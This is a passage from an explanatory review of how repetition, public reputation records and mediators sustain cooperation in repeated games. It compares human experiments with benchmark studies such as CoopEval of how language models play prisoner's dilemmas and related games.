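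People behave partly as this reasoning predicts. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games with a random ending to games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length, and found significantly more cooperation with the random ending. A later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018), covers a public goods study that found no difference in overall contributions between the two, although contributions fell more steeply towards the end when people knew the length.

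Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, ran ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match, while the other four still cooperated to the end. Those four scored lower than they could have, because defecting in the last round is best whatever a player expects the partner to do. Defecting in round 9 as well makes sense only for a player who expects the partner to defect in round 10. The other four never did, so GPT-5 probably chose the highest-scoring strategy against them.

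### Folk theorems and the choice of equilibrium

Grim trigger can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. James Friedman proved in 1971 that players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than the base game's equilibrium, if δ is high enough. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result in 1986 by using harsher punishments. With these, players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than that player can secure when the others try to minimize their payoff (with a technical condition for three or more players). The extension adds no new outcomes in CoopEval's four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by defecting, which is the same as the payoff from mutual defection.

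These folk theorems also cover some unequal arrangements. Suppose player 1 always cooperates, while player 2 cooperates for three rounds and defects in every fourth. Player 1 averages 1.5 and player 2 averages 2.25. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so at a high enough δ the threat of mutual defection can keep player 1 cooperating. Defecting in every round also remains an equilibrium. Repetition therefore creates what the economist Jean Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches", in which the players must choose among equilibria.

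### Tit-for-tat and the trouble with mistakes

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments to find out which strategies do well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He invited 14 game theorists to submit strategies for the first, in which the game had a fixed length. The second had 62 entries, and its matches ended at random, with an expected length of nearly 300 rounds. *Tit-for-tat*, one of the simplest entries, won both. A player using it cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's previous move.

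A tit-for-tat player never earns more than its partner in a single match. Over ten rounds of the running example, it earns 9 against someone who always defects, and the defector earns 12. But two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. In a population split equally between the two types, tit-for-tat players average 14.5 and constant defectors average 11. Tit-for-tat does well because it loses little to defectors and gains a lot with partners willing to cooperate.

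Tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate is less credible than grim trigger's. If both players use tit-for-tat and one defects once, the other's retaliation leads them to take turns earning 3 and 0. At δ = 0.8, retaliating is worth 3 / (1 − δ²), or about 8.3, to the retaliator, while letting the defection pass and returning to mutual cooperation is worth 10. A selfish player would let it pass, so although mutual tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium at this δ, it is not subgame perfect.

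An accidental defection sets off the same alternation, and each player's average drops from 2 to 1.5. Another slip can end the alternation or turn it into lasting mutual defection. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) calls this a "death spiral". Grim trigger does even worse, since a single slip leaves both players at 1 for the rest of the match. This is a practical problem in CoopEval, where a model that submits a 90% chance of cooperating will defect by chance in about one round out of ten.

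More forgiving strategies recover faster but deter defection less. *Generous tit-for-tat* overlooks some defections, 10% of them in Payne and Alloui-Cros's version. A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats a move that earned 2 or 3 and changes one that earned 0 or 1. After a slip, two such players defect together once and then return to cooperation. This punishment is too mild in the running example, because a deliberate defector gains 1 and then loses only 1 in the next round, which may never come. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore not an equilibrium for any δ below 1.

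### How people play

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. Most participants played several repeated games in a row, each with a random ending and a fixed partner, so the data show how behaviour changes with experience. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people cooperate in the opening round at three values of δ, for payoffs at which cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 1/3 upwards:

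| Repeated game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to δ, cooperating only 13 percentage points more when it is high than when it is low. By the fifteenth game the gap is 61 points, because cooperation has fallen at low δ and risen at high δ. Participants seem to learn partly from the partners they happen to get. Someone whose last partner cooperated in the first round was 12 percentage points more likely to do the same in the next game, usually with a different person.

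Even experienced players often fail to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. In the seventh game, 49% of players opened with cooperation in treatments where it was an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. One reason is the risk of cooperating alone. In the running example, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect should cooperate only if δ is at least 2/3, above the 1/2 needed for equilibrium. At δ = 0.8, a 25% chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where the required chance was small.

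One of the pooled experiments used payoffs with the same proportions as the running example and a δ of 3/4. An estimated 40% of its participants played tit-for-tat, 21% played grim trigger and 30% always defected. The remaining 9% played suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection, and nobody cooperated unconditionally. Across the survey, most people always defect or play grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Few play win-stay, lose-shift, despite its success in computer simulations.

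### What CoopEval's models do

Language models cooperate far more once the game repeats. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices rose from about 10% without a mechanism to 77% with repetition. Tewolde and colleagues then varied δ and the number of rounds in the visible record:

| Rounds in the record | δ | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.8 | 1.85 |
| **3** | 0.7 | 1.86 |
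| **3** | 0.8 | 1.77 |
| **3** | 0.9 | 1.84 |
| **4** | 0.8 | 1.85 |

Neither change produced a trend. The middle setting, which CoopEval uses in its main experiments, had the lowest payoff, so the differences are probably mostly due to chance.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned influencing the partner's later behaviour or judging whether to trust the partner, two considerations that barely appeared under mediation or contracts. Explicit appeals to reciprocity were less common and came mostly from Gemini-R and Claude.

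Repetition worked less well in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. This goes against Axelrod's advice never to be the first to defect. Defecting this early is harmful because the partner has not yet seen any cooperation, and a partner who follows grim trigger will never cooperate again.

In the public goods game, players also cannot punish a free-rider without hurting those who still contribute. If one player free-rides and one of the two contributors stops in protest, the free-rider's payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, but the remaining contributor's payoff also falls, from 1 to 0.5. The remaining contributor then has good reason to stop too. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models find this game hard because they have to handle several partners at once. In this game, the models' reasoning focused heavily on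 their own payoff and comparatively little on influencing the other players.

A longer record of past rounds can reduce cooperation, although in theory it should help by letting players punish for longer. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) paired agents that saw the last 2 rounds with agents that saw the last 80. In the trust game, the long-memory agents defected while their short-memory partners tried and failed to restore trust. In a three-player public goods game, a single long-memory agent was enough to draw forgiving partners into a cycle of punishment.

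Some of the stronger models in that study, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B, resisted this effect. They mentioned past defections in up to about 90% of their written reasoning but still cooperated at high rates, because they also considered the value of future cooperation. CoopEval tested memory lengths of only 2, 3 and 4 rounds, a range far too narrow to reveal an effect like this, so its finding that memory length makes little difference should not be extended to long histories.

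### Do models reason from the incentive?

If models cooperate because the future is valuable, one might expect them to cooperate less when the future is likely to be short. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation stayed flat as δ varied. This only partly replicates the results of Pal and colleagues, although Tewolde and colleagues report it as a replication.

Pal and colleagues asked each of their five models 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, and repeated this for values of δ between 0.5 and 0.99. Claude's and Llama's responses did not change with δ. One of GPT-4o's responses rose and fell with no clear trend. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as δ fell and the future shortened, as theory would suggest.

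Ignoring δ isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The grim-trigger condition only requires δ to reach a threshold, so a player who understands it may behave identically at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Every δ in CoopEval's test is above the prisoner's dilemma's threshold of 1/2, and also above the stricter threshold of 2/3 for a player unsure of the partner. The payoffs in Pal and colleagues' test also imply a threshold of 1/2, which equals their lowest δ.

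In their results, Llama answered with grim trigger at every δ, which was an equilibrium each time. Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted their answers to δ in the expected direction but never reached an equilibrium.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a better test that lowered δ below the threshold. Their tournaments mixed language models with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, with δ at 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. They report that the models played differently as the horizon changed, and that the horizon often appeared in the models' stated reasons. But most of the adaptation came from Gemini, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even where this was ruinous. The researchers ran each of these tournaments only once, with models as small as GPT-4o mini.

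A model can also mention the horizon without weighing it properly. In one example from Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gemini cites a 25% chance of the game ending as a reason to defect for short-term points. But the expected number of rounds after that one was three, and the partner was a generous tit-for-tat program that would have answered cooperation with cooperation.

The strongest evidence that models respond to whether a game will be repeated comes from CoopEval's one-shot baseline, where the same models almost always defected. A one-shot game is equivalent to a repeated game with δ = 0. CoopEval does not show how the models behave when δ is between 0 and 0.7, the range that contains the threshold.

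Letting models reason before they answer may make them more likely to cooperate. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always, although the game still had several rounds. CoopEval's prompt contains a similar instruction, but its models mostly cooperated under repetition. CoopEval states δ and lets most models write out their reasoning, whereas Pal and colleagues required a one-letter answer without explanation. Perhaps the instruction leads a model to defect when it must answer at once, while a model that can work through the game takes into account the points it would lose later by defecting. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different model versions.

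Results from older models suggest that their cooperation was more a matter of habit. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 stayed forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. These opponents did not react to the models' moves, so each act of cooperation lowered the model's payoff without making the opponent more likely to cooperate later. The models could not detect this at the start, but they had 100 rounds in which to do so.

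At the other extreme, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, even when its partner went back to cooperating. This is effectively the grim trigger strategy. But the games had a fixed number of rounds, and backward induction leads to defection anyway when the end is known, so the behaviour alone can't show whether GPT-4 was punishing its partner or reasoning back from the last round.

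Comparisons with people also need to account for experience. *Playing Against the Machine* describes the continuation probability δ as the strongest influence on human cooperation in repeated games, but that is true of experienced players. People in their first repeated game barely respond to δ. CoopEval's models, which also barely respond to it, are closer to these beginners because they start each match with no record of earlier ones.

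Differences between the games are harder to explain by careful reasoning about incentives. The thresholds alone suggest that cooperation should be easiest to sustain in the traveler's dilemma and hardest in the trust game. CoopEval's models did the reverse, with normalised scores under repetition of 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.89 in the trust game. The traveler's dilemma offers four prices and a series of reasons to undercut, and several models began undercutting in round 1. They may have trouble spotting the cooperative plan, whether or not the future is long enough to support it.

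## Showing players a stranger's record

A seller on a large marketplace may never meet the same buyer twice, so a buyer who gets bad service may have no chance to retaliate. But if later buyers can look up what the seller did, they can punish the seller instead. Researchers call this *indirect reciprocity*. Players help those who have helped others, which gives everyone a reason to keep a good record. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published the best-known model of it in 1998.

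A small community can sometimes sustain cooperation without records. The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive among changing partners even if each player knows only their own past games. Players cooperate until someone defects against them, and then defect against everybody. One defection spreads from partner to partner until it comes back to the player who started it, and under some conditions that prospect deters a patient player. But a single mistake spreads the same way and ends cooperation for everyone.

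In a large enough population the trouble never comes back. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, study a game in which no two players ever meet twice. They prove that if players see only their own games, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for everyone to defect always. If everyone can see everyone's actions, cooperation becomes an equilibrium once

δ ≥ c / b,

where c is what cooperating costs a player and b is what the partner gains. In the running example c is 1 and b is 2, so the threshold is 1/2, the same as with a fixed partner. In theory, then, a public record can fully replace a lasting relationship. The difficulty is in deciding how players should read it.

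### Two rules for judging a record

Under *image scoring*, the rule in Nowak and Sigmund's model, only a player's actions count. In the simplest form of the rule, a player who cooperated last time is good and one who defected is bad. Under the *standing* rule, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, the partner's reputation also counts, so defecting makes a player bad only if the partner was good. Under both rules, players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

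Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan play the prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs and all start out good. Dan defects in round 1. The other three follow whichever rule is in force.

| Round | Meeting | Under image scoring | Under standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Dan defects against Ana, who cooperates | Dan becomes bad | Dan becomes bad |
| **2** | Ben meets Dan and defects | Ben becomes bad | Ben stays good |
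| **3** | Cleo meets Ben | Cleo defects and becomes bad | Cleo cooperates and stays good |
| **4** | Ana meets Cleo | Ana defects and becomes bad | Ana cooperates and stays good |

Under image scoring, Ben loses his good reputation by punishing a defector. Cleo then loses hers by punishing Ben, and Ana loses hers by punishing Cleo, though none of the three broke the rule.

Image scoring also gives Ben a reason not to punish Dan. Suppose Dan will defect in round 2 whatever Ben does. If Ben defects too, he earns 1 but becomes bad. Cleo then defects against him in round 3, while he cooperates to become good again and earns 0. If Ben instead cooperates with Dan, he earns 0 in round 2, stays good and earns 2 with Cleo in round 3. Punishing Dan is worth 1 to Ben, and cooperating with him is worth 2δ, or 1.6 at δ = 0.8. Ben will punish only if δ is at most 1/2.

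But players will cooperate with good partners only if δ is at least 1/2, because defecting gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round. Both requirements therefore hold only when δ is exactly 1/2. Above that, a selfish player cooperates even with defectors, so the threat of punishment disappears. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a study of how agents learn to judge one another, likewise describes image scoring as evolutionarily unstable. The standing rule avoids the problem because Ben stays in good standing whether he cooperates with Dan or defects, so he does better by defecting and earning 1 instead of 0.

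Standing is one of several rules that work. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa compared a large family of them in 2004, and eight that sustain cooperation became known as the "leading eight". Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, define four common rules by the name a player earns in each situation:

| Rule | Cooperates with a good partner | Defects against a good partner | Cooperates with a bad partner | Defects against a bad partner |
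|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |

The rules differ only in how they treat dealings with bad partners. Ben is judged good for punishing Dan under simple standing and stern judging, both among the leading eight, but bad under image scoring and shunning. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that all eight can sustain cooperation when δ exceeds c/b and players can almost always see a partner's reputation. In its simulations, simple learning programs that began by always defecting could learn each of the eight strategies when its matching rule was in force.

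### How far back the record must go

Cleo can apply the standing rule to Ben only if she knows that Dan was already bad when Ben met him. Ben's record shows that he and Dan both defected in round 2, but it would show the same thing if Ben had set out to exploit a good player. So she also needs Dan's record from round 1. To check that Dan's defection then was not itself a fair punishment, she needs Ana's earlier record, and so on back to the start.

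This is why Tewolde and colleagues need the long history to prove that cooperation under reputation is subgame perfect. Their proof uses a strict version of standing in which a bad name is permanent. Two players cooperate if both are good and otherwise play the base game's equilibrium. (The paper's wording mentions only the partner's name. Taken literally, that would have a bad player cooperate with good partners who are defecting against them, so presumably the rule covers both.)

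If bad reputations are permanent, the threat of punishment weakens as more players lose their good standing. Suppose only two of ten players are still in good standing, and they meet. A player who defects gains 1 now but loses 1 in each later round in which the two meet again, which is about one round in nine. Deterring that defection requires a δ of at least 0.9. The theorem still holds, because it only requires δ to be high enough, but the threshold of 1/2 assumes that all players are in good standing.

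With a shorter record, Tewolde and colleagues use grim trigger, in which a player defects whenever the visible history contains a defection by anyone. Players don't have to tell Ben apart from Dan, because nobody defects in equilibrium. But this is only a Nash equilibrium, so the threat to defect need not be credible.

Kandori's 1992 paper also describes a solution that needs less information, in which each player carries a label that a fixed rule updates after every game. The next partner reads only the label, instead of tracing the player's past games, the past games of those partners, and so on. This requires everyone to accept the rule and someone to apply it honestly.

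### What CoopEval's players saw

CoopEval shows models game histories instead of labels, and each model judges the histories itself. The Reputation− version lists the partner's games from the last three rounds, including what the other player did in each. The Reputation+ version adds the earlier games of the partner's past partners, and of their partners in turn, within the same three rounds.

A sample prompt in the paper shows how hard the fuller record is to judge. The reader of the prompt defected in round 9 against Agent #6. Agent #6 had defected in round 8 against Agent #7, who also defected. The reader's defection was a fair punishment if Agent #7 was good, but it wronged a good player if Agent #7 was already bad, because Agent #6 was then right to defect. The reader can't tell which is true without information from round 7, and the record starts at round 8.

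Reputation raised cooperation much less than repetition did, and Reputation+ raised it less than Reputation−. The normalised scores, with 0 for general defection and 1 for full cooperation, were:

| Game | No mechanism | Reputation− | Reputation+ | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
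| **Trust game** | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

In the traveler's dilemma, showing players a stranger's record worked no better than having no mechanism, partly because of how the models played round 1. In the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, all the models except the two Gemini configurations undercut or free-rode between 50% and 100% of the time, even though their partners had not yet defected. The players who did this then had a record that began with a defection.

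Results did not improve in later rounds. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. More surprisingly, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. The models hardly ever appealed to reciprocity in their written reasoning, and 58% of it mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, a far higher share than under any other mechanism.

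The models showed less goodwill towards a partner who had cooperated in the last round than towards one with no record. This could simply mean that trust falls once play begins. All players start together, so partners without a record exist only in round 1. From round 2 onwards, the models have seen other players defect, and a partner who cooperated last round may have defected the round before.

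### Shorter records and shorter futures

Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the record and δ for reputation too, again only in the prisoner's dilemma. The average payoffs were:

| Rounds in the record | δ | Reputation− | Reputation+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| **3** | 0.7 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| **3** | 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| **3** | 0.9 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| **4** | 0.8 | 1.42 | 1.41 |

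They conclude that a shorter record and a lower δ are associated with more cooperation, and call this counterintuitive. A lower δ makes a good reputation less valuable, so it should reduce cooperation if it has any effect.

The trend appears when comparing the extremes of the table, but it is uneven. At δ = 0.8, two rounds of history gave the highest payoffs, but four rounds gave slightly higher payoffs than three in both versions. Under Reputation+, payoffs rose again between δ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9. Individual models' payoffs also varied widely. Gemini-B earned 1.09 under Reputation+ in the main setting and 1.89 with one fewer round of history. Random matching adds to this noise, since a model's payoff depends on whom it meets and when.

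Some of the apparent effect of δ may come from CoopEval's weighting of rounds. Round 1 carries 30% of the weight at δ = 0.7 but only 13% at δ = 0.9. If models cooperated 80% of the time in round 1 and 40% afterwards, regardless of δ, their payoff would be 1.52 at δ = 0.7 and 1.45 at δ = 0.9. That difference of 0.07 is about a third of the drop under Reputation−. Under repetition, where cooperation held up better, payoffs showed no such trend with δ.

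The table also weakens the claim that the fuller record does harm. Both versions average 1.44 over the five settings. In the main experiments, nearly two thirds of the gap between them comes from the trust game.

### Too much to read, or no agreed meaning?

Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. Tewolde adds in his own account that the players had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting what they read.

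Overload may well explain why Reputation+ scored far below Reputation− in the trust game, but it does not explain why Reputation− scored so far below repetition. Three rounds of a partner's games are not much more to read than three rounds of one's own games with that partner, yet the score in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 0.77 with repetition to 0.41 with Reputation−.

The missing norm is a better candidate, though the models may instead share an unhelpful norm. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of actions in a three-player game, given everyone's reputation. With only basic information about the game, both approved of cooperating and disapproved of defecting in almost every case, which is close to image scoring. If the models in CoopEval judge in the same way, they will treat Ben as they treat Dan. They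 will also gain nothing from Reputation+, because image scoring ignores everything Reputation+ adds. This is a conjecture, because CoopEval used other versions of GPT and Gemini.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a shared meaning helps. In their donation game, one player in each pair decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other. The recipient then posts a public message about the decision, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. Six of the eight models never cooperated without messages. When messages were added, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode.

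They then replaced the messages with a 1 or 0. When the models weren't told which number meant good, cooperation fell sharply. Telling them helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full messages. So both an agreed code and the judgment in a written message matter. A recipient who writes that a donor acted unfairly has done some of the interpreting that CoopEval leaves to the next partner.

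Zhu and colleagues also found that cooperation generally rose with the weight on future payoffs, especially in reasoning models. Theory predicts this, but CoopEval reported the opposite trend. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly defected even with messages, as theory also predicts. Models can evidently respond to the value of a good reputation when the record is easy to interpret.

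The two studies differ in other ways that favour the gossiping players. Zhu and colleagues set the weight on the future to 0.99 by default, far above CoopEval's 0.8, and report results for communities built on a single model. CoopEval mixes six configurations, including GPT-4o and Qwen, and Tewolde and colleagues note that a few uncooperative players can spoil a reputation system for everyone. Two cooperative models that meet under repetition play only each other for the whole match, whereas under reputation they go on to meet everyone else, and any defection they suffer or commit there carries over to the next game. This may account for as much of the shortfall as either of the main explanations.

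Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had language models play a donation game in which they saw a partner's last move and the last moves of earlier partners. Each model played only with copies of itself, which weakens an otherwise natural comparison with Reputation+. Zhu and colleagues also object that the games had a fixed end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium and any that occurred cannot have been a response to the incentives.

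Tewolde and colleagues leave records with a built-in norm to future research. *SODE* (2026), another test of language models, partly tests this by showing a model a stranger's public score, set high, medium or low, before a single game. It also tests separately whether models behave better when told that others can see their actions. A selfish player gains nothing by rewarding a good score when there is only one round, so the design can show whether models habitually respond to reputation, but testing the equilibrium requires later rounds. A more direct test would rerun CoopEval with one added line stating each partner's current standing.

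### How people compare

People may read records much as the models do. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2001) as evidence that simple rules, which look only at what someone did, describe human behaviour better than standing does. If so, people rely on a rule that should unravel in theory. One possible reason is that the temptation to break the rule is small. In the running example at δ = 0.8, Ben gives up only 0.6 units by punishing Dan under image scoring, a loss he may not notice.

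Tewolde and colleagues also contrast their results with an experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), which suggests that people give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. The contrast is loose, as Tewolde and colleagues partly acknowledge. The experiment examined *upstream* reciprocity, where someone who has received help passes it on to a third person without consulting a record. Helping a stranger out of gratitude is quite different from checking a seller's history before buying, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would have done better than the models in CoopEval.

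### Starting again under a new name

A record deters defection only if players can't escape it. In the running example, if players can change names freely and everyone trusts newcomers, a player who defects in every round and takes a new name after each one earns 3 per round, while an honest player earns 2. No value of δ changes this, because the defector starts each round without a bad record.

The remedy is to make new names worth less than old ones. Suppose established players defect against a newcomer for one round, and a newcomer who cooperates in that round counts as good afterwards. A player who defects and starts again under a new name gains 1 now but earns 0 instead of 2 in the next round. At δ = 0.8 the expected loss is 1.6, which exceeds the gain and so deters defection. But honest newcomers also lose those 2 units.

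Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded in 2001 that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one that imposes such dues on newcomers. They also discussed charging an entry fee, which keeps out people who can't afford it, and letting each person obtain a free name only once. For software agents, the last option means tying each name to an owner, since an owner could otherwise register the same agent repeatedly.

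Experiments suggest that language models would be vulnerable to players who change their names. Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, and the others cooperated with it less the more often they met it. An agent that changed its name after each defection would keep receiving the cooperation that others offer at the start. In CoopEval, players keep the same identifying number throughout, but they cooperated more with unknown partners than with partners who had just cooperated. If that holds for newcomers who arrive in later rounds, which CoopEval does not test, even a player with a good record would benefit from discarding it.

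## Handing the decision to a mediator

Repetition and reputation both depend on later rounds, in which other players can respond to a defection. A mediator can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a game played only once. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied a reliable third party that offers to act for the players by a rule it announces in advance. Players who decline can still take any action in the base game, and the mediator can influence them only through the actions it takes for those who delegate. Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, compares the mediator to a broker in a market or a router in a communication network.

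In the running example, the mediator follows a simple rule. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Delegating becomes a third action alongside the original two:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
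| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

For player 1, delegating beats cooperating in every column. If player 2 doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting, because the mediator defects for a lone delegator. If player 2 delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, so player 1 doesn't need to guess what player 2 will do.

Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone to delegating gets 1 either way. But that player loses nothing by switching, and gains if the other player delegates too. Under grim trigger, by contrast, a player who cooperates with a constant defector loses 1 unit in the first round.

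The mediator's action when only one player delegates matters most. A sample prompt in the CoopEval paper describes a mediator that cooperates whether one player delegates or both do. Delegating to it is the same as cooperating, so if one player delegates, the other can defect without delegating and earn 3.

In the public goods game, the mediator should contribute the players' units only if all three delegate, and otherwise let those who delegated keep theirs. If it also contributed when only two delegated, the third player could stay out, keep their unit and earn 2 instead of 1.5. When the mediator requires all three, a player who stays out while the other two delegate earns at most 1, and delegating is again weakly dominant.

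### When the best action depends on the other player

Tewolde and colleagues note that no rule of this kind makes delegating weakly dominant in the trust game or the traveler's dilemma. The difficulty is choosing how the mediator should act when only one player delegates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can simply defect, because defecting is best whatever the other player does, but the other two games have no such action.

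In the trust game, player 1 should invest if player 2 will share and hold back otherwise. When player 2 doesn't delegate, the mediator can't tell whether player 2 will share, so it must choose one action for both cases, and either choice sometimes leaves player 1 worse off than acting alone.

A lone delegator in the traveler's dilemma has the same problem, because no single price is the best reply to every price the other player might choose. For example, the best reply to a price of 2 is 2, while the best reply to a price of 5 is 4.

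Delegating can still be a Nash equilibrium in these games. In the trust game, the mediator can invest and share if both players delegate. If only one delegates, it can hold back on the investor's behalf or keep everything on the other player's behalf. Each player then earns 10 when both delegate and at most 4 by leaving alone. In the traveler's dilemma, the mediator can post 5 for both sellers or 2 for a lone delegator, so a seller who leaves earns at most 2 instead of 5.

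Players can also reach this cooperative equilibrium by ruling out actions step by step, the same reasoning that led to the bad outcome in the base game. In the trust game, delegating is weakly dominant for player 2, and once player 1 expects player 2 to delegate, player 1 should delegate too. In the traveler's dilemma, sellers can rule out 5, then 4, then 3, as before. That leaves posting 2 or delegating. Delegating is never worse than posting 2, and it earns 5 if the rival also delegates.

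A better-informed mediator would make even this reasoning unnecessary. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Routing Mediators*, compare mediators with different information. Suppose the mediator could observe the action of a player who stayed out and play the best reply to it for the lone delegator. In the trust game, it would then invest for player 1 if player 2 shares and hold back otherwise. Delegating would be weakly dominant for both players, and the same change works in the traveler's dilemma.

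McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, use mediators that can see such actions. They criticise mediators that rely on punishment, with an example in which people choose among restaurants of limited capacity. When one person doesn't delegate, a punishing mediator sends everyone else to that person's restaurant, and the crowding hurts the delegators too. Their *Pareto mediator* instead changes the delegators' choices only in ways that leave none of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishment doesn't hurt the lone delegator, because defecting is both the punishment and the delegator's best action.

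### How a mediator differs from an adviser

Correlated recommendations also involve a third party, but a player who ignores a recommendation doesn't change what the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who ignores advice to cooperate gains 1, because the other player still cooperates. A player who leaves the mediator loses 1, because the mediator then defects on the other player's behalf. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) likewise describes these mediators as doing more than sending messages, since they can play for anyone who permits it.

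The players also can't change their minds after delegating. In a repeated game, each player has to be willing to punish a defector when the time comes. A mediator carries out the published rule automatically, so its threat is credible as long as the players trust it to follow the rule.

### Groups that leave together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone. Robert Aumann's *strong equilibrium*, from 1959, also requires that no group can change its members' strategies together so that every member gains.

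The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. Mutual defection isn't one because both players gain by switching to cooperation together, and mutual cooperation isn't one because either player gains by defecting alone. With the mediator, delegation by both players is a strong equilibrium, because a player who stops delegating on their own gets at most 1 and no outcome in the table gives both players more than 2. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a *strong mediated equilibrium*.

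The requirement becomes harder to meet with more players, because more groups might leave. In the public goods game, if two players leave together, the mediator does not contribute the third player's unit. The two who left earn 1 each if both contribute or both keep their units. If only one contributes, that player earns 0.5. None of these options gives both players more than the 1.5 they each earned by delegating, so delegation by all three is also a strong mediated equilibrium.

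Tennenholtz also reports a result for symmetric games, in which all players are interchangeable. If the number of players is divisible by k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k), some mediator can achieve the highest possible total payoff in an equilibrium that no group of up to k players can profitably leave. An even number of players guarantees this for groups of up to two, and a multiple of six guarantees it for groups of up to three. If the number isn't divisible by k!, such an equilibrium may or may not exist. Tennenholtz gives the example of Israel's parliament, whose 120 members meet the condition for groups of up to five, though they can't hand their votes to a mediator.

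### Conditional commitment without a mediator

Players sometimes don't need a mediator if each can make a binding promise that depends on the other's promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who promises unconditionally to cooperate gets 0 if the other defects. A promise that holds only if the other player makes it too avoids that risk.

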